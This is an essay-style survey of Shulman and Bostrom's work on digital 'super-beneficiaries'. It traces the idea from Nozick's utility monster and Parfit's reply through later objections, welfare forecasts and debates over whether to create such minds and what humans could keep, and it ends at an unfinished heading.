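# Digital super-beneficiaries: Shulman and Bostrom on sharing the world with digital minds

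## From Nozick's utility monster to the super-beneficiary

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) argued that if people learn to build such minds, some of those minds could get far more welfare than any human can from the same resources. Welfare, or well-being, means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Most moral theories give some weight to how much good a resource would do its recipient, so these minds might have a stronger claim than humans to energy, income and public aid. Shulman and Bostrom called them super-beneficiaries, and asked whether anyone should create them and how humans could live beside them.

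The idea comes from an objection to utilitarianism, particularly total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of welfare across all who ever live. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the political philosopher Robert Nozick described "utility monsters", beings that gain more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. If you gave such a being your dinner, its pleasure would exceed your hunger, and the same would be true if you also gave it your neighbour's. A total utilitarian would have no reason to stop giving it resources, and Nozick concluded that the theory seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

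### Parfit's reply

Derek Parfit replied to Nozick in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and repeated the reply more briefly in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986). He described a world where billions of people live on starvation rations while the utility monster holds everything else. A small fraction of the monster's resources would relieve all that misery, so leaving them with the monster would do more good only if its life were millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. Parfit asked readers to think of the luckiest person they knew and then imagine a life a million times better. He thought nobody could do this, even dimly, and that a case nobody can imagine is a poor test of a moral principle, though in 1984 he allowed that it might serve as a partial test.

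Parfit then described "another Utility Monster", a population he called Z, in which an enormous number of people live lives barely worth living. They don't suffer, but the only good things in their lives are muzak and potatoes. Because there are so many of these lives, Z contains more total happiness than ten billion excellent ones, so total utilitarians have to rank it higher. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Z's extra happiness comes from the number of lives instead of the quality of one. It is easy enough to imagine, since you can picture one drab life and then suppose that there are very many. Parfit granted that the Earth's limited resources would never let anyone produce Z, but he considered this a merely technical obstacle that doesn't protect total utilitarianism from the objection.

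The contrast between Nozick's monster and Parfit's population Z is less sharp than Parfit made it. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng objected in 1989 that nobody can really imagine population sizes like Z's either. One can answer that we don't need to picture the number to see that no number of muzak-and-potatoes lives would be enough. But a defender of Nozick can likewise say that we don't need to picture the monster's bliss to judge that no amount of it would justify starving everyone else.

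### How fast welfare rises, and how high it is

In 2025 the economist Gregory Ponthiere challenged a different step in Parfit's reply, the assumption that a utility monster must be extremely well off. Ponthiere argued that the monster receives resources because of its marginal welfare, which is how much its welfare rises with one more unit of resources, regardless of how well off it already is.

For example, suppose A and B must share 101 units of something. From x units, A gets a welfare of 10√x and B gets √x. Each further unit adds less welfare than the last for both of them, but A's marginal welfare is 5/√x and B's is only 1/(2√x). Total welfare is highest when these two rates are equal, because otherwise moving a little from the person with the lower rate to the person with the higher one would increase it. The rates are equal when A has a hundred times as much as B, so A gets 100 units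 and B gets 1. Total welfare is then 100 + 1 = 101, compared with about 78 under an equal split.

If we subtract 200 from A's welfare at every level of resources, A ends up at −100 and B at 1, so A is much worse off than B. The best split is still 100 and 1, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the marginal rates. A now looks less like a glutton than like a patient with a terrible illness and an expensive but effective treatment.

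Ponthiere turned the idea into a definition. Let N ordinary people and one candidate monster, m, share a quantity X, so that an equal share is X/(N+1). Everyone's welfare U rises with resources at a diminishing rate, and U′ is the marginal rate. Choose a fraction S, at least 0 and below 1. Then m is an *S-utility monster* if, for every ordinary person j,

Uₘ′(X − N·S·X/(N+1)) ≥ Uⱼ′(S·X/(N+1)).

This condition means that if every ordinary person gets only the fraction S of an equal share and m gets all the rest, one more unit still does at least as much good for m as for anyone else. When it holds, the utilitarian split leaves each ordinary person at most S times an equal share. In the example, B keeps 1 unit and an equal share would be 50.5, so A is an S-utility monster for any S from about 0.02 upwards. Ponthiere did not fix a value for S. How little is too little is an ethical question,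 and he thought that requiring S = 0, which leaves the others with nothing, would be too strict.

This refutes Parfit's claim that the monster must have a superb life, but it doesn't fully answer his worry. The utilitarian split can't produce a smaller sum than the equal split, so a lone monster's gain over its equal share must at least match the total loss to everyone else. With eight billion losers, that gain has to be at least eight billion times the average loss. Subtracting 200 from A's welfare lowers A's starting point but doesn't change how much A gains. If ordinary people have the welfare function √x, a single monster would need a welfare function of roughly 270,000√x before the utilitarian split left eight billion others with a tenth of an equal share. Such a monster is about as hard to imagine as the one Parfit had in mind.

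Groups are another matter. Ponthiere defined an *S-collective utility monster* as a group of O people, alike in their welfare functions, who together meet the corresponding condition:

Uₘ′([X − N·S·X/(O+N)]/O) ≥ Uⱼ′(S·X/(O+N)).

The left side is now the marginal welfare of a group member who holds only 1/O of what the group has taken. Because each further unit does less good, this condition is much easier to meet than if one member had to make good use of everything alone, so no member needs to be extraordinary. If the group is as large as the rest of the population, members with a welfare function of about 4.4√x are enough to push everyone else down to a tenth of an equal share.

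Ponthiere's own candidates were people who live longer. Someone with K times the normal lifespan can spread the same resources over K times as many years, so they have less to use each year and an extra unit does them more good. The long-lived form an S-collective utility monster once K exceeds 1/S + (1/S − 1)·N/O. Ponthiere applied this to Australia, dividing the population at the median age at death. The longer-lived half live about 40 per cent longer, and a utilitarian would give each member of the other half about 83 per cent of an equal share. Ponthiere didn't call this predation, and few people would.

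Nozick might still have objected. Ponthiere reads him as objecting to the reason for the transfer, because a state may not make one person suffer to spare another greater suffering when each is a separate being who is owed respect. That objection applies as much to losing 17 per cent of an equal share as to losing 98 per cent.

### The 2020 paper and its terms

Shulman and Bostrom began from Nozick's utility monster and Parfit's version of it, a vast population. Parfit had shown that population size has no conceptual limit, and they argued that size is only one of several ways digital minds could get more benefit than humans from each unit of resources. Nozick had used his monster as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom described it as something engineers might build.

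Shulman and Bostrom changed their terminology between drafts. The abstract of version 1.1 referred to issues arising from digital "utility monsters", and when Aaron Gertler linked to that draft on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 December 2020, their file was named monster.pdf. By version 1.8, also dated 2020, the abstract no longer mentioned monsters. They explained that the phrase is pejorative and potentially offensive when applied to beings that simply have unusually great needs or can live extraordinarily good lives. The final version, Shulman and Bostrom (2021), is the last chapter of *Rethinking moral status*, edited by Clarke, Zohny and Savulescu (2021) and published by Oxford University Press.

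Shulman and Bostrom replace "utility monster" with two new terms. A *super-beneficiary* is "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". A *super-patient* is a being with superhuman moral status. Clarke and Savulescu (2021) explain in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* that a being has moral status when its interests matter morally for its own sake, and that the usual view gives all ordinary adult humans the same "full" status and animals a lower one.

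A being can be a super-beneficiary without being a super-patient, and vice versa. A super-beneficiary may get more relief from a dose of painkiller than you would, while a super-patient may get the same relief as you but have it count for more morally. Shulman and Bostrom thought that the utility monster corresponds most closely to the super-beneficiary. They rested most of their case on super-beneficiaries because philosophers dispute whether any moral status above the human is possible. Digital minds with only human status could still have extreme claims to resources if they turned those resources into well-being efficiently enough.

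How efficiently a mind produces welfare depends on what welfare is, and philosophers disagree about that. Shulman and Bostrom tried to make an argument that would hold whichever account turned out to be right.

Hedonists hold that welfare is pleasure minus pain, so only a conscious mind can have any. Preference theorists hold that a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it wants. On this view, welfare may not require consciousness. If a system has preferences whenever beliefs and preferences are a convenient way to explain its goal-directed behaviour, then software can clearly have them. Some preference theorists exclude malicious wishes or unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns, or count only wishes that the person endorses on reflection. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, achievement,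 friendship, moral virtue and the appreciation of beauty, are good for us by a standard partly independent of our attitudes. Shulman and Bostrom also discussed the Aristotelian view that to live well is to flourish, by exercising one's characteristic capacities or fulfilling one's nature. They listed nine paths to superhuman welfare, some available on only one of these accounts and others on almost any.

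Their definition doesn't settle whether a super-beneficiary must keep benefiting from additional resources. Suppose a digital mind's only wish is that somebody press a particular red button at least once. A single button is enough to satisfy it completely, which looks like superhuman efficiency. But once the button has been pressed, its marginal welfare from further resources is zero, so it isn't a utility monster in Ponthiere's sense, and a utilitarian with resources to spare would help someone else. Such minds could seriously compete with human interests only if there were a great many of them, or if someone could always make another.

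### Efficiency and numbers

David Mathers, writing for the consultancy Arb Research, followed a neutral *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* (2022) with *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2022). The first item on his list is an apparent confusion between individual and collective outweighing. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary by how efficiently a single being turns resources into welfare. Yet the first of their nine paths is reproductive capacity, meaning that digital minds could soon outnumber humans because people can copy software quickly and cheaply. This is a reason to expect digital minds to produce most of the world's welfare, but not to think that any one of them turns resources into welfare better than a human does, or that digital minds as a group do it better than humans as a group.

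Suppose one human and 99 digital minds share 100 units of resources, and each has a welfare of √x from x units. Total welfare is greatest when each gets 1 unit. The digital minds then hold 99 per cent of the resources, but the human still has an equal share, just as if the other 99 were human. If each digital mind instead has a welfare of 2√x, the best split gives the human only about a quarter of a unit. At 10√x, the human gets about a hundredth of a unit. Adding more minds shrinks the equal share, which is a large loss for a human who once had all 100 units, but in this example only the digital minds' greater efficiency pushes the human below an equal share.

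However, when returns diminish, a larger population can get more welfare from the same resources, even if no member of it is unusual. If welfare is the square root of resources, one person with 100 units has a welfare of 10, while a hundred people with 1 unit each have a total of 100. This holds for humans as well as software, as Mathers argues, but software can multiply far faster. The gain also depends on each new life needing few resources before it is worth living. Parfit warned that raising each person to that level takes many resources, which the curve √x leaves out because it starts at zero welfare for zero resources.

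Mathers conceded that the fault might be only a misplaced subsection. The drafts give this reading some support. The abstract of version 1.1 presented two kinds of "utility monsters": mass-produced minds with interests like ours, whose claims collectively outweigh ours, and single minds with much stronger claims than any human. Parfit had already applied "utility monster" to a whole population, so the term could cover both kinds. "Super-beneficiary", the term that replaced it, is defined as *a being* and covers only the second, but reproduction stayed on the list after the change.

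The difference matters outside utilitarianism too. In *How Robots and Monsters Might Break Human Moral Systems* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had already applied Nozick's monster to robots capable of superhuman pleasure. He noted that inviolable individual rights look like a good defence against such a robot but seem vulnerable to a "fission/fusion monster", which can split into many individuals and merge again. A rule of equal shares for every individual has the same weakness. It protects the human completely against one ecstatic robot, but under it the 99 ordinary digital minds get 99 units out of 100, however little those units add to their welfare.

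## Could digital minds get far more welfare from the same resources?

Shulman and Bostrom described nine ways in which they could, most of which work only on some accounts of welfare.

| Path | How a digital mind could do better than a human | Accounts of welfare on which it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | People can copy a finished mind quickly and cheaply | Almost any |
| Cost of living | A year of digital life may take far less energy and money | Almost any |
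| Subjective speed | Faster hardware fits more lived time into a calendar year | Any on which more lived time means more welfare |
| Hedonic skew | Designers can leave out boredom and much pain, so more of life is pleasant | Hedonism, and others that count pleasure as a good |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures may be more intense than any a human brain can produce | Hedonism, and others that count pleasure as a good |
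| Inexpensive preferences | Wishes can be very easy to satisfy | Preference accounts |
| Preference strength | Wishes may be stronger than any human's | Preference accounts |
| Objective list goods and flourishing | Knowledge, virtue, friendship and achievement can go beyond human limits | Objective list and Aristotelian accounts |
| Mind scale | A much larger or smaller mind may yield more welfare for its cost | Any, depending on how welfare rises with size |

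Shulman and Bostrom consider the overall case fairly robust because only one of the nine paths has to work for super-beneficiaries to be possible. If each path had an independent 30 per cent chance of working, there would be about a 96 per cent chance that at least one would work. The actual chances are linked, because all nine paths fail if computers can't be conscious and welfare requires consciousness. Having several paths helps more against narrower doubts, since someone who doesn't believe in superhuman pleasure may still accept that digital lives will need few resources.

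### Shorter and cheaper lives

Copying would make digital minds numerous, but it could also make their lives short. Replacing a human takes nine months and produces a baby, whereas an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately start a copy of the newest version with all its abilities. Owners would therefore often gain by erasing outdated minds. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that many minds might then die soon after starting, although they were mature and could have lived for a very long time on subsidised hardware. If dying young is a great loss, such minds have an especially strong claim to help. It is unclear, however, whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If it is the same person, deleting one of many copies might not be a death.

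Shulman and Bostrom gave a hypothetical example in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as many years of digital life as of human life. In a shortage, anyone who wanted to save as many years of life as possible would give the energy to the digital minds. Mathers objected that Shulman and Bostrom called such savings plausible but gave hardly any evidence beyond the falling price of hardware.

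*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), a paper from the research group Rethink Priorities, gives figures for a rough check. Shiller assumes that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Nvidia's B200 chip can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ at a precision common in AI work and draws 1,000 watts, so matching one brain would take about 220 watts, not counting cooling. The world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or a little over 400 watts per person. On these figures, the electricity used per person could run only about two digital minds.

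This comparison is crude, because it ignores the fuel that humans burn for heat and transport, and because real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed. Shiller estimates that chips become around 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, and at that rate the ratio would reach 120 to 1 in about twelve years. The larger uncertainty is how much computing a mind needs. Llama-2 7B, a small language model that Shiller uses as an alternative benchmark, needs about 700 times less computing than the brain estimate. If a mind could run on that little, today's chips would already exceed the 120-to-1 ratio in the example.

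### Does a faster mind live longer?

Computer chips run at clock speeds millions of times higher than the firing rates of neurons. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than we do. They argue that if such a mind lives through a thousand years of its own time in one calendar year, we should count a thousand years of welfare.

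The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, estimated, however, that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well above a human's. A mind at double speed therefore gets about as many years of life per dollar as two minds at normal speed, so speed alone doesn't make life cheaper. But it does remove diminishing returns to income, because a digital mind with ten times the income could live ten times as much in the same period, which a human can't do.

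Suppose a human gets √x units of welfare from x units of resources and a digital mind gets x. The human's marginal welfare is 1/(2√x), which falls to the digital mind's constant rate of 1 once the human has a quarter of a unit. A utilitarian would give the digital mind everything beyond that quarter, however much there was. So a single mind could be Nozick's utility monster even if it felt no better at any moment than an ordinary person does.

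This assumes that we should measure pleasure and pain by how long they feel to the mind experiencing them. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued against that assumption in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) and named Shulman and Bostrom as relying on it. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five is no better off for the mistake, so felt duration can't matter because of what we believe about time. If it matters, it must be because of how the experience itself feels, and Mogensen examined two theories of what that feeling is.

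Cognitivists explain how long an experience feels by the speed of thought relative to outside events. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. On the cognitivist theory, this was because the student's thoughts sped up while the car didn't. Mogensen replied that a pain is no worse merely because you think faster while you have it. Faster thinking might make the pain more intense by leading you to dwell on it, but that wouldn't change its duration.

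The other theory is about perception. People sometimes see a spinning disc turn backwards, as wheels do in films, even under constant light, and some researchers infer that experience comes in separate frames. If every frame feels equally long, a mind with more frames per second has more felt time. But the number of frames may not be what matters. Mogensen thinks a mind with continuous experience is possible. If we counted its unbroken pain as a single frame, we would have to say that eight hours of pain was no worse for it than one second.

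One possible answer is that we are briefly unconscious between frames, so a faster frame rate fits more pain into the same minute. Mogensen showed that this effect would have a ceiling. If each conscious percept lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, closing all the gaps multiplies the pain by at most 1 + y/x. With percepts and gaps of 50 milliseconds each, speeding up could at most double the pain. It could make a pain a million times worse only if percepts filled about a millionth of our waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

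Many people find a thought experiment more persuasive than either theory. In it, tiny probes record all of Simone's neural activity from birth, and after her death people use the recordings to simulate her life on computers. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Each simulated Simone has the same experiences in the same order and can't tell how fast the simulation is running, so it seems both lives must feel equally good.

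Mogensen objected that we can't call two experiences indistinguishable until we decide which moments to compare. If we match moments by clock time, the fast Simone is at school while the slow one is still in her cradle. If we match them by felt time, we have already assumed that felt time is what matters. If we allow any one-to-one matching, the test is too lax. Suppose one mind exists for one second, in constant pain and with almost no memory, and another just like it exists for two. We can pair each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one, and neither mind could tell its moment from the other's, yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

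Defenders of felt time can also argue that every run performs the same computation, and that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has no clock. Mogensen answered that experience happens in time, so a model without time must be incomplete.

Another reply doesn't need a theory of computation. If two brains were identical except that every physical process in one ran twice as fast, it is hard to see why the faster brain should get only half the pleasure from the same events. The point about incomplete models allows that clock time could matter here, but gives no reason to think it does. The example of the two short pains doesn't settle the question either. A brain that is in pain for two seconds instead of one, at the same speed, goes through twice as many neural events, whereas the fast and slow brains go through equally many. Someone who thinks the amount of processing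 is what counts could therefore agree with Mogensen about the short pains but disagree about Simone.

If a pleasure's duration is measured in clock time, running a happy mind faster takes more hardware and adds no welfare. Running it more slowly would then yield more welfare from the same hardware, since at half speed it would need about half the hardware for each hour of pleasure. Mogensen doesn't draw this conclusion, which is strange enough to count somewhat against measuring pleasure by clock time.

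### Stronger pleasures and preferences

Shulman and Bostrom think that human pleasure is scarce because it evolved to motivate our ancestors to reproduce. Hunger limits the pleasure of eating, libido limits the pleasure of sex, and boredom reduces most other pleasures. Future technology might free humans from these limits too, but rebuilding a living brain could be expensive and might destroy things about ourselves that we value. Designing a digital mind from scratch avoids both problems.

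Shulman and Bostrom's argument about the range of pleasure and pain also starts from evolution. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating can add nearly as many. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers might be able to build minds whose pleasures are at least as intense as our worst pains.

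Mathers doubted that a mind could function if it never tired of a pleasure, because it might repeat that pleasure forever. A hedonist could call that life excellent, but an objective list theorist who thinks a good life needs a balance of goods could not. Maximising any one good, such as friendship, knowledge or virtue, might likewise crowd out the others.

Another weakness of the objective goods path is that Shulman and Bostrom mainly describe how much of these goods a digital mind could attain, not how efficiently. Such a mind might keep more and deeper friendships than a human can, pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation, or do what is right from its first day to its last. But a super-beneficiary has to achieve such things with few resources, and a mind with ten times our knowledge is no more efficient than ours if it takes ten times the resources to run. They also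 admit that it is less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be on an Aristotelian account.

Claims about superhuman intensity also require a way to compare feelings between minds. Mathers suspected that the best way to do this implies that every conscious mind has the same peak pleasure. If so, digital minds could not surpass humans through hedonic range, but they could still do so through hedonic skew, by spending far more of their lives near the peak.

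The strength of preferences is also hard to compare between minds. Economists represent an agent's preferences by a utility function u, which assigns each outcome a number such that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected number. But 10u + 3 describes the same choices, because multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant never changes which option ranks highest. So if Ann's numbers run from 0 to 1 and a machine's run from 0 to 1,000, we can't tell from those ranges whose preferences are stronger.

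We could rescale the numbers representing each agent's preferences to run from 0 to 1, which would give every agent roughly equal weight. Shulman and Bostrom objected that a thermostat might then count as much as a person, and that this ignores the emotions we normally use to judge how much someone wants something. Powerful agents might also refuse to cooperate on those terms. But if we weight preferences by bargaining power instead, we come close to "might makes right". Mathers replied that none of this shows that a digital mind would have stronger preferences than ours, and preference strength looks like the weakest of the nine paths.

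Scoring every mind's preferences on the same scale from 0 to 1 would strengthen the argument that digital minds with easily satisfied preferences could get more welfare from the same resources. The mind that only wants someone to press a red button would need almost no resources to score 1, while few humans ever get everything they want. Some theorists don't count such trivial wishes toward welfare. To address this view, Shulman and Bostrom suggested that designers could give digital minds ordinary wishes for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources.

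A commenter on Mathers's post suggested comparing intensities by starting with a digital copy of a human brain and changing it step by step. If one step only makes the neurons that cause pain more sensitive, and the input stays the same, the new brain's pain is probably more intense than the old one's. The same method could work for pleasure, and a chain of such steps might lead to a mind that feels far more than any human. The commenter admitted that we might know only that a feeling had become stronger, not by how much. The method is also hard to apply when some changes raise intensity and others lower it, and we may learn little from it about minds built very differently from ours.

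The same commenter raised a problem for the idea that all minds share the same extremes. Suppose your worst pain is 20 times as intense as your best pleasure, and mine is 40 times as intense as my best pleasure. If our best pleasures are equal, my worst pain is twice as bad as yours, so we can't share both extremes. Mathers conceded that this probably rules out the simple version of equal scaling.

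### Larger and smaller minds

The most efficient size for a mind depends on whether welfare grows faster or slower than resource use as minds get bigger. Suppose a mind that uses c units of resources has a welfare of cᵃ. Then B units can run B/c such minds, with a total welfare of B × cᵃ⁻¹. If a is below 1, tiny minds are the most efficient, and insects may already have a far greater total capacity for welfare than humanity. If a is above 1, putting all the resources into a few giant minds produces the most welfare.

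Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if welfare grew faster than resource use up to about our size and more slowly after that. Shulman and Bostrom consider this an unlikely coincidence, except perhaps if welfare is defined by reference to human life. If a is exactly 1, every size is equally efficient, and digital minds gain nothing from being larger or smaller. That is also a special case, but it doesn't require the relationship between welfare and resource use to change at the size of a human brain.

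Even if the human brain were the best size for producing welfare, its structure might not be ideal. Much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people are just as aware as sighted people and have the same moral status. Someone designing a digital mind only for welfare could leave such parts out.

### Forecasts of capacity and numbers

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mostly researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers, other academics and forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about digital minds with roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more. For the questions below, respondents had to assume that the first such mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Caviola and Saad warned that their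 sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

Respondents to one question estimated what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's welfare capacity. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, the mean was 23.1 per cent, and the most common answer was 0. Sceptics thought that ten years was too short and that companies would earn more from many simple systems. Some doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, or that "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Others saw no obvious upper limit on welfare and argued that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. They also thought that faster hardware could multiply experiences, or that utilitarians might build such minds deliberately. In *Why digital minds could be a big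 deal*, Saad finds the case for super-beneficiaries convincing despite the respondents' doubts.

We can learn little from these answers about super-beneficiaries in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, because the survey question was about capacity, not efficiency. A mind with 2,000 times our capacity that uses 5,000 times the resources would count in the survey, though it turns resources into welfare less efficiently than we do. The survey would exclude a mind with ordinary human capacity that runs on a hundredth of our resources, even though that mind would be a super-beneficiary.

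The same respondents' median estimate was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind, and of a trillion within ten. Many thought that anyone with enough computing power to create one digital mind would be able to run many copies, although others expected weak demand, energy shortages or government limits to slow growth. A few expected a much longer wait, and the mean for a billion was about 89 years, excluding those who answered "never". Respondents could doubt that giant minds will matter much and still expect such totals, since a great many minds of ordinary capacity would be enough.

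Shiller estimated the number of digital minds, not their welfare, and counted AI systems with enough observable traits such as stable goals, personality, learning and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. Shiller added up forecasts for particular uses, from virtual friends to robots, and got a median of about 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The mean for 2050 was higher, at 12 billion, because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous populations. Shiller expects demand to limit these numbers more than computing power does, and many of the minds would be idle most of the time. If a billion virtual friends each ran for six hours a week, for example, they would be active for about as many hours in total as 36 million minds running constantly.

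## What super-beneficiaries would be owed, and whether to create them

Shulman and Bostrom separated the question of whether to create super-beneficiaries from that of how humans should respond if such minds already exist. The answers can differ, just as someone with no duty to have a child must still feed a child they have.

### The case for creating them, and Agar's case against

Total utilitarians would want to create super-beneficiaries. If good new lives make the world better, a future without such minds loses most of the value it could have had. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that many people who value good new lives would have to call this permanent loss an existential catastrophe.

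If everyone followed the same reasoning once the minds existed, humans would hand over all their resources and die out as soon as they were no longer useful. In the earlier examples with √x, humans always kept a little, because the first small amount of resources did them so much good. But real people need a lot of food and energy just to stay alive. At the 120-to-1 ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, a total utilitarian would keep a human alive for another year only if that year was worth more than 120 years of digital life. This needn't involve prejudice against humans, since the utilitarian would choose the same way between two groups of humans if one needed 120 times as much energy.

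The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, treated such overriding claims as a reason not to create the beings who would have them. He wrote about "post-persons", enhanced humans with a higher moral status than ours, whom Shulman and Bostrom would call super-patients. Once post-persons existed, their needs would come before ours, but nobody has a duty to create them, and those needs never arise if we don't.

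Agar assumed that post-persons would treat us as we deserve, and still expected us to suffer. Most people accept that a few power plant workers may have to die if that is the only way to stop a reactor from destroying a town, but they don't accept killing people in medical experiments, however useful the results. Agar suspected that humans are protected from such experiments only because no beings with a higher moral status exist. We conduct lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and we wouldn't give a monkey priority over a human patient for those treatments. Post-persons might be just as entitled to experiment on us, and owe us as little in return.

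Thomas Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replied that the comparison with monkeys is unfair because humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. He proposed asking instead whether monkeys would be worse off in a world where humans treated them only in justified ways. He argued that they might not be worse off if morality required humans to compensate them fully.

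Douglas also argued that the value of the new lives could outweigh uncompensated harms. His example is a world with all of today's sentient animals but no persons, and a godlike observer who can add persons. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas doubted that adding them would be wrong. However, everyone who reads this example is a person and so belongs to the group that gains, which may make it more persuasive than it should be.

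Only part of Agar's argument applies to super-beneficiaries. If a digital mind has the same moral status as a human, it has no more right to experiment on us than another human does. But it could still be needy in the way that worried Agar, because public aid would nearly always do it more good than it would do a human.

### Is it good to add happy people?

Agar's argument depends on the claim that we have no duty to create beings with good lives. Shulman and Bostrom linked this to the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict person-affecting view, we have duties only to existing people, so we would have no reason to create super-beneficiaries, and a duty not to if they would harm people alive now. Shulman and Bostrom noted that this view wouldn't protect a later generation of humans if our choice changed which people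 are born. Those who lost out couldn't complain that we had made them worse off, because otherwise they would never have existed.

They also objected that the strict view gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. An example of Parfit's shows the problem, here with numbers from Frank Hong's *Group prioritarianism* (2024). If we conserve the environment, present and future people both have a welfare of 100. If we exploit it, present people have 110, and a different set of future people have 50. Most of us think we should conserve, yet exploitation makes nobody worse off, since the people with 50 would not otherwise have been born.

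Mathers replied that this doesn't refute everyone who thinks that adding happy people is neutral. Some future people may exist whatever we do about the climate, so even the strict view could give us a reason to protect them. Mathers didn't rely much on this point, because preventing climate harm still seems good when it changes who is born. The more serious point was that someone can think adding happy people is neutral without thinking that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off. They could hold that future people should have good lives, whoever they turn out to be, but that it isn't better to have more of them.

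Mathers is right about the logic, and this position avoids any duty to fill the universe with happy digital minds. But it may not protect humans from replacement. If a next generation of people with a welfare of 100 each is better than one of different people with 50 each, then a generation of super-beneficiaries with 10,000 each also seems better than one of the same number of humans with 100 each. Anyone who rejects this conclusion needs another reason to prefer human descendants.

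Person-affecting views also offer little protection once digital minds exist, because those minds are then among the people whose welfare counts. If running a mind faster gives it more life, then paying for faster hardware benefits someone who already exists.

Many people who see no reason to create happy lives still see a strong reason not to create miserable ones. On these asymmetric views, the most important thing about super-beneficiaries may be that similar engineering could produce their opposite. A "disutility monster" would be a digital mind whose suffering, even in a brief life, was so severe that it mattered more than all other suffering in the world. Shulman and Bostrom thought people with asymmetric views should accept large losses to existing humans to prevent such lives.

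Some asymmetric views could even require us to create happy super-beneficiaries. These views hold that we must keep the future's total welfare above zero, but have no duty to make it as high as possible. If the future would otherwise contain minds with a combined welfare of −1,000, we would have to create enough happy minds to outweigh that, but would have no reason to create more.

### Could humans keep more than an impartial share?

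Many deontologists, who think that rights and duties limit what we may do for the sake of good results, would reject the demand to hand everything over. They see giving away your own property as generous but optional, and giving away other people's as wrong. Mathers warned against assuming that deontological theories imply this just because their proponents think so. At least one paper argues that contractualism, usually counted as deontological, requires as much giving as utilitarianism does. Mathers hadn't read that paper but guessed that its argument wouldn't require us to give everything to super-beneficiaries, who would probably not die or suffer badly without our help. But some might die, because an owner may delete a digital mind that can't pay for its hardware. Property rights also protect only what people already own, so they don't settle who should get public money or unclaimed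 resources.

Another defence of human privilege appeals to bargaining power. On some contractarian theories, just terms are those that self-interested parties would agree to, so humans could claim a large share while they were much more powerful than digital minds. Adopting this principle is risky for humans because digital minds could claim the large share as soon as they became more powerful than humans.

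Bernard Williams offered a defence of favouring humans that doesn't depend on power. Some philosophers call our special concern for humans a prejudice like racism, but Williams thought they were mistakenly projecting human attitudes onto the universe, according to *The Human Prejudice*, the University of Oregon's announcement of one of his lectures. The universe has no ranking of species that we could get wrong by favouring our own. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), by the group Speaking of Research, imagines aliens attacking the Earth and quotes the only question Williams thought would then be left, "Which side are you on?"

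However, people can criticise loyalty to humanity without claiming to speak for the universe. As the course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out, people who judge that humans are not more important also do so from a human point of view. We still have to decide which group loyalties are acceptable. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, a defence of Williams, responds to similar complaints from Julian Savulescu, who thought Williams underestimated how much loyalty to humanity resembles racism and ignored how arbitrary species membership is.

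Shulman and Bostrom asked whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They granted that states already favour their own citizens over foreigners who are poorer and would benefit more. But people once used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

Shulman and Bostrom allowed that unequal treatment need not be unjust, since some digital minds may differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. But that doesn't justify treating a close digital copy of a human mind worse than a human, or giving a mind less because it differs from us in ways that make its needs more important.

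Humans might instead favour members of their own communities over distant strangers, but digital minds could be members too. Someone who works every day with a digital adviser or assistant may have closer ties to it than to a human on the other side of the world. The principle would therefore protect some digital minds and leave out many humans.

### Hong's group prioritarianism

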